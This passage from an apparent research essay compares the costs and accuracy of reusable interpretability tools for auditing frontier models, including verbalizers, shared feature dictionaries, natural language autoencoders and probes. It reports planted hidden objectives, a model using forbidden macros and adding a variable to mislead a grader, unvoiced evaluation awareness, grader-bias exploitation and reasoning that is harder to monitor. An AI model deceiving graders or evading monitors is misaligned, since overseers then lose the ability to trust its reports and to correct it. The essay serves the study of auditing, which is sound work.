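| Adapting to each target, at $3,000 | $5,000 | 40 |
| Ten extra misses per 100 targets, at $30,000 each | $2,000 | 100 |
| The same misses, at $50,000 each | $0 | Never |

A missed behaviour in a frontier model could easily cost more than $50,000. If it does, then on these assumptions an interpreter that misses ten more behaviours per 100 targets than per-model analysis does is not worth training, however many targets there are, unless the auditor uses it only to decide which models to analyse in detail.

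Whether a developer has 25 or 100 targets depends on whether each fine-tuned variant of a model counts as one. *The Appeal and Reality of Recycling LoRAs with Adaptive Merging* (2026) reports that Hugging Face hosts more than 1,000 fine-tuned variants of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a popular open model. A company that lets customers fine-tune its frontier model could have as many variants of that model, and would need to check them quickly.

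A company that audits only its own releases has fewer base models but many snapshots of each. An amortized interpreter saves less on each snapshot than it would on an unrelated model, because per-model analysis also gets cheaper when the targets are closely related. An analyst who has studied one snapshot can try the same prompts and hypotheses on the next. If this lowers the cost of later analyses from $10,000 to $4,000, the saving per target in the first row falls from $8,000 to $2,000, and the break-even number rises from 25 to about 100. The count toward break-even also starts again with each new base model, unless the company can reuse some of the old interpreter.

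Sharing an interpreter across questions and inputs pays off much sooner. The computing time for activation oracles grew about ninefold between 8 and 70 billion parameters, roughly in proportion to model size, while the estimated computing needed for a cross-layer transcoder grew much faster than model size. If the trend for oracles continued, one for a model with 2.8 trillion parameters would take about 3,600 H200-hours, or $10,800 at an assumed $3 an hour. Suppose answering a question about the model's activations costs an analyst $100 with per-model tools, or $10 with the oracle, including a quick check. The oracle would break even after 120 questions, which a single audit could easily exceed.

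Introspection adapters can also answer more than one kind of question. Shenoy and colleagues trained an adapter on 200 questions, including some about how the model would respond to a particular prompt and some about whether it had a particular behaviour. The adapter's accuracy on the behaviour questions exceeded 90%. The extra questions needed new labels but no new fine-tunes, so a developer can get more use out of a collection that took a lot of computing to build by asking more questions about each network in it.

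## How can a shared interpreter be adapted to a new frontier model?

An interpreter built for one base model no longer fits when the developer moves to the next. The developer can avoid some of the new spending by keeping part of the old interpreter and fitting the rest to the new model. Methods of this kind are semi-amortized: they start from a shared function's answer and then optimise it for the single case. If φ₀ is the shared answer for a case x, and L is a loss that depends only on x and the answer, each further step is

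φₜ₊₁ = φₜ − η ∇L(φₜ; x)

where η sets the size of the step.

The small SAE with three feature directions 120° apart shows how this works. When features 1 and 2 are both active with strength 1, the encoder returns 0.5 for each, and the squared error is 25%. One step on the reconstruction error, with η = 0.5, raises both strengths to 0.75 and cuts the error to about 6%. A second step raises them to 0.875 and cuts the error to under 2%. Starting from the encoder's output instead of zero saves only one step here, but it helps more when the search is long or could settle on a wrong answer from a bad start.

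An auditor can adapt a shared interpreter to a new model by adjusting a single answer, the connection between the interpreter and the model, or all of the interpreter's weights. The more the auditor adjusts, the more the work resembles per-model analysis. Because the auditor doesn't know the right answers for the new model, the adjustment mostly relies on losses that can be computed without them, such as reconstruction error.

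A recipe may need adjustment when it is reused on a new model. In *loracle-olmo3-32b-v3*, ceselder reports that the Olmo interpreter needed extra injection strength, and attributes this to Olmo's architecture, which applies normalisation at a different point in each layer. At twice the usual strength, the loss was 1.926 with the right direction tokens and 2.470 with another adapter's. Only the recipe carried over, and the new interpreter still had to be trained on 27,398 adapters.

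### One decoder for several model families

*Universal Activation Verbalizer* keeps much more of the old interpreter. It places an adapter between the target and a shared language model, the decoder. The target reads a text of at most 64 tokens, and the adapter translates one of the target's activations into 64 vectors of the size that the decoder uses for words.

In the first stage of training, the decoder stays fixed while the adapter learns to produce vectors from which the decoder can reproduce the text. In the second, the adapter and a LoRA on the decoder train together on about 950,000 questions and answers about the texts. The decoder never receives the texts themselves. For the next target, the team freezes the decoder and its LoRA and trains only a new adapter of about 241 million parameters. The same questions work for every target model because they are about the texts, not the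 model.

The scores in the table measure how close the answers are in meaning to the correct ones, where 1 is a perfect match. The last two rows show earlier self-explanation methods, in which a copy of the target explains the target's activations.

| Method | Qwen3-4B activations | Llama 3.1 8B activations |
|---|---|---|
| Reused Qwen3-4B decoder, new adapter | 0.347 | 0.346 |
| Qwen3-4B decoder, trained for this target | 0.344 | 0.369 |
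| Copy of the target as decoder | 0.344 | 0.379 |
| LatentQA | 0.327 | 0.370 |
| Activation oracle | 0.234 | 0.362 |

Reusing a decoder trained on Llama's activations did not lower the score when the new target was Qwen, but reusing a Qwen-trained decoder for Llama lowered it by 0.023, to below both earlier methods. A developer therefore can't assume that a reused decoder will be as good as a new one.

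A shared decoder can also be smaller than its target. For a target with 12 billion parameters, training a full-size copy as the decoder took 7.1 GPU-hours per epoch (one pass through the data) in the first stage and 26.5 in the second. Training a decoder with 4 billion parameters took 2.7 and 11.6. The smaller decoder's validation loss was 0.059 higher, which makes each token of the correct answer about 6% less likely on average. The savings come from the smaller decoder and from storing the target's activations in advance, so the target doesn't have to stay in memory. They don't include any savings from reusing a trained decoder.

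Among four targets from other families, the 4-billion-parameter decoder did best on the largest, Yi-1.5-34B, which is more than eight times its size. This is promising for frontier models, because an interpreter as large as its target is expensive to train. But a frontier model could be hundreds of times the decoder's size, and may represent things that a small decoder can't describe.

The answers are still too unreliable for an audit. Two judging models each checked 50 answers per task. On factual questions, 64–70% got the topic at least partly right, but only 24–30% got the details partly right. For summaries, the figures were 8–16% and 4–6%. When the target had read that Syria was pulling security forces out of parts of Lebanon, the decoder described Lebanese forces moving into a refugee camp. All these questions were about text the target had just read. A secret fine-tuned into the target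 is not in that text, so the adapter is not directly trained to pass it on.

Adapting an interpreter can also make it worse at tasks it was trained on earlier. A decoder trained on classification and summaries scored 0.314 on those tasks, but only 0.195 after further training on factual questions alone. Training on all the tasks together kept the score at 0.314 and worked almost as well for factual questions as training on them alone. A developer who updates an interpreter should therefore include the earlier tasks in the new training data.

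### Attaching a new model to an old dictionary

A new SAE needs new labels for its features, which is one of the largest costs of per-model analysis. Wu and Che (2026), in *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models*, try to label features once and reuse them. They train one dictionary on several reference models that read the same text. If h₁ to h_k are the reference models' activations, a shared encoder E turns them into one list of feature strengths, z, and each model i has its own decoder Dᵢ:

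z = E(h₁, …, h_k)

ĥᵢ = Dᵢ z

One feature, for example, responds to phishing, secret tracking and other deceptive requests. To attach a new model, Wu and Che freeze the dictionary and fit only a new decoder, D, which predicts the new model's activation h from z. This is a simple linear regression. They then analyse the residual, the part that does not fit:

r = h − Dz

A separate small SAE learns features for r. These features have no labels yet, so the auditor has to interpret them but can concentrate on what is new.

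Because the feature strengths z come entirely from the reference models, an auditor has to run all of those models on every text, and anything specific to the new model should end up in the residual. The method is therefore a kind of comparison between the new model and a panel of known models.

Wu and Che used five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They trained one dictionary without Mistral and another without Qwen, then attached the omitted model to each dictionary. The dictionaries left 59% of the variance in Mistral's activations and 73% of the variance in Qwen's unexplained, compared with 31–53% for the models used in training. The existing labels therefore covered less than half of the variance in either new model.

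To test whether the residual exposes hidden objectives, Wu and Che used LoRA adapters to train three into each new model: promoting an invented dessert brand, defending Ptolemy's astronomy, and advocating the Flying Spaghetti Monster. They collected answers that showed the objective and matched answers that did not, trained a residual SAE on both, and ranked its features by how much more active they were on the first group. A feature for the planted objective ranked first in all six runs. For Mistral, they also trained an ordinary SAE and a crosscoder, a dictionary trained jointly on two models, both with the same dictionary size as the residual SAE. The best relevant feature ranked 12th on average in the ordinary SAE and 9th in the crosscoder.

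Suppressing the six most distinctive residual directions also removed the behaviour. The models showed it in 58.8% of answers at suppression strength 14, 5.0% at 15, and none at 16. Wu and Che caution that such strong suppression can make answers generic, and they treat it as a diagnosis rather than a repair.

These tests are easier than an audit because Wu and Che already had prompts that brought out each objective, so they didn't have to search for an unknown difference. With such prompts, an auditor could find the 12th feature in a list almost as easily as the first. The main gain is in labour and computing, since fitting the decoder for Mistral took only 300 ordinary documents.

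The choice of reference models determines what counts as unusual. When Qwen was attached to the shared dictionary, its residual features included ones for justifying emergency powers and media shutdowns. Suppressing them reduced its law-and-order framing of social issues from 100% of test answers to 42%. Wu and Che point out that the dictionary might have captured these features if the panel had included models more closely related to Qwen. A frontier developer would probably use its own earlier models as the panel. Bad behavior inherited from those models would then look normal, while every new ability would add to the residual.

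### Do models share enough for an interpreter to carry over?

Different models seem to represent many things in similar ways. *A Negative Result on Cross-Model Activation Transfer in a Pythia Multi-Hop Setting* (Zhang and Xin, 2026) cites work by Chen and colleagues, who used simple linear maps to transfer SAE features between language models of different sizes and found the features substantially compatible. Some computations also recur across models. Claude Haiku 3.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 both appear to choose a rhyme before they write the line that ends with it, though they may not represent this plan in the same place. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that the plan in Opus may matter most at a different layer from the one they tested, or be spread over several tokens.

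Zhang and Xin set a stricter test by asking whether one model can use another's activations. They chose two Pythia models, with 160 million and 410 million parameters, that share a design and a tokenizer. They fitted a linear map to predict the larger model's activations from the smaller one's, and the predictions had a cosine similarity of 0.97 to the real activations. They then inserted the predicted activations into the larger model while it answered 396 multi-step reasoning questions.

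| What the larger model received | Answers containing the correct one |
|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 8.8% |
| Text written by the smaller model | 8.3% |
| Translated activations, added weakly | 9.3% |
| Translated activations in place of its own | 0.3% |
| The same, rescaled to the usual length | 0.8% |
| Its own activations, reinserted | 8.8% |

The gain from weak addition is within the noise. The larger model did badly even without interference, and text from the smaller model didn't help it either, so the smaller model may have contained no useful information to transfer. The collapse under replacement is better evidence, because a translation that kept what the larger model needed would have left its score near 8.8%. The translated vectors were also about 80 times too short, but correcting their length barely helped.

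Even a similarity of 0.97 leaves an error about a quarter as long as the activation, and the information specific to one question may lie in that error. Cárdenas Piepereit (2026), in *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models*, found an extreme case of this problem. When activations were averaged over all tokens, almost any two words had a similarity near 1, because the first token dominated the average regardless of the text.

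Cárdenas Piepereit left out the first token and trained small networks to translate activations between models from different companies. For three pairs of ordinary language models, the translated activation was closest to that of the right question, out of 20, in 45–50% of cases, compared with 5% by chance. For FLAN-T5, which processes text in both directions, the result was no better than chance. Cárdenas Piepereit then inserted the translations into the two receiving models, Phi-3 and Mistral, and checked whether the text they wrote resembled the right question. From Qwen2 to Phi-3, it did in 7 of 30 trials, against none with a wrong question's activation, though this is weak evidence with so few trials. The two pairs that translated into Mistral had no successes.

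Reading across models seems to need less than this, because a reader only has to extract an answer, while an inserted activation has to support everything the receiving model computes next. In the pairs with Mistral, the translation preserved enough to identify the question about half the time, although Mistral could not use that information. A reader can also learn to use its input. The verbalizer's adapter is trained on whether the decoder answers correctly, whereas Zhang and Xin trained their map only to match activations. They conclude that useful transfer probably requires training on what the receiver does with the result. Their failure is therefore a poor reason to give up on shared interpreters.

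But reading information from the target model doesn't show that the model uses it. Testing that requires intervening on the target itself, and shared features can help. Wu and Che took dictionary features associated with refusing harmful requests and used each new model's fitted decoder to turn them into directions in that model. Adding these directions raised refusals of harmful requests from 28% to 58% for Mistral and from 74% to 98% for Qwen, and neither model refused any of 100 harmless requests. This probably worked where direct transfer failed because the directions were fitted to the target, even though the features came from other models.

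### What developers do with frontier models

Anthropic used natural language autoencoders (NLAs) in its pre-release audits of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview. An NLA's two models start as copies of the target model, so Anthropic trains a new NLA for each new Claude model. The training method and data carry over. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues could use the same texts and summaries for Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6 because the summaries describe the texts, not the model.

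They do share an NLA across versions of one model. They usually start it from a snapshot taken after supervised fine-tuning or early in reinforcement learning. They report that it also appears to work on the pretrained model and other offshoots, though they did not study this carefully. A developer can therefore train the interpreter while the model is still training and have it ready for the final snapshot.

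For the open model Gemma 3 27B, the reinforcement learning stage raised the share of variance explained from 38% to 71%. It took 1.5 days on 16 H100s, which is 576 H100-hours, or about $1,150 at $2 an hour. If the time grew in proportion to model size, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters would need about 60,000 H100-hours, or $120,000, plus the supervised stage. A frontier developer can afford this for every base model. Using the NLA is a tighter constraint than training it, because it generates about 500 tokens for each activation. Explaining every token of a 10,000-token transcript would take five million tokens.

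In one audit test, Opus 4.6 had to do a sum with a code tool that the researchers had rigged to return 492 instead of 491. It reported 491 and did not mention the discrepancy. The NLA's explanations suggested that the model had worked out 491 in advance and relied on that. An attribution graph supported this account by showing that features for "ends with 91" were already active on the original problem. This division of labour is sensible because the NLA supplied a hypothesis quickly and per-model analysis tested it. In another case, Mythos Preview had instructions not to use macros, used one anyway, and added a variable indicating that it had not. Its written output contained no reasoning about this, but the NLA described the variable as a way to mislead a grader.

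Fraser-Taliente and colleagues marked a transcript if any of 50 sampled explanations indicated that Opus 4.6 suspected an evaluation. They marked more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten the model never voiced suspicion. By comparison, they marked 2 of 50 transcripts of ordinary coding work, and both were about designing evaluations. A developer who reads only what the model writes would have missed most of this suspicion and could put too much trust in good behaviour during tests.

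They also gave automated investigators the version of Haiku 3.5 that exploits a grader's known biases. Investigators with an NLA could identify the underlying cause of the model's behavior without access to its training data, which earlier tools had not reliably achieved. SAEs did not reliably help. The NLA did not significantly increase the number of individual bad behaviors the investigators found. It began as a copy of the model under investigation, so it may have inherited some of the model's information about those biases.

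Anthropic also fits other tools to each model. *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview, describes an SAE trained on a snapshot from late in that model's training, with features such as "strategic manipulation" and "avoiding suspicion". In its June card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic reports that interpretability analyses show that when the model occasionally takes reckless actions, it is aware that they are transgressive. Internal signs that the model was thinking about a grader increased during training and were less common in deployment. The September card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 also analyzes the model's internals. In it, Anthropic describes Mythos 5.1 as among its most capable models at controlling what it writes in its reasoning, and takes this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

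OpenAI's published safeguards for GPT-6 Astra rely heavily on that written reasoning. According to its safety overview, OpenAI monitors everything the model does in internal use, including its chains of thought, and requires it to pass an alignment evaluation before staff can use it. The system card adds that monitoring covers all external use of Astra with tools, but that Astra is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Transformer, Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said that the ability to monitor a model in this way "has no good substitute now". Activation interpreters are an obvious candidate, but they are a poor replacement for a monitor that reads everything because they make false claims and take a lot of compute to run on every token.

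Google uses a simpler tool, the activation probe, to help detect misuse in public versions of Gemini. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes research behind these probes. Each probe is fitted to one model, but probes are so small that fitting one to a new model takes little computing, and the labelled examples can be reused. The best results with little computing came from combining probes with a language model prompted to classify the same conversations. Probes needed diverse training data as well as a suitable design to work across varied conditions. A probe can detect only the kind of misuse chosen in advance, so it would not reveal behaviour that nobody thought to look for.
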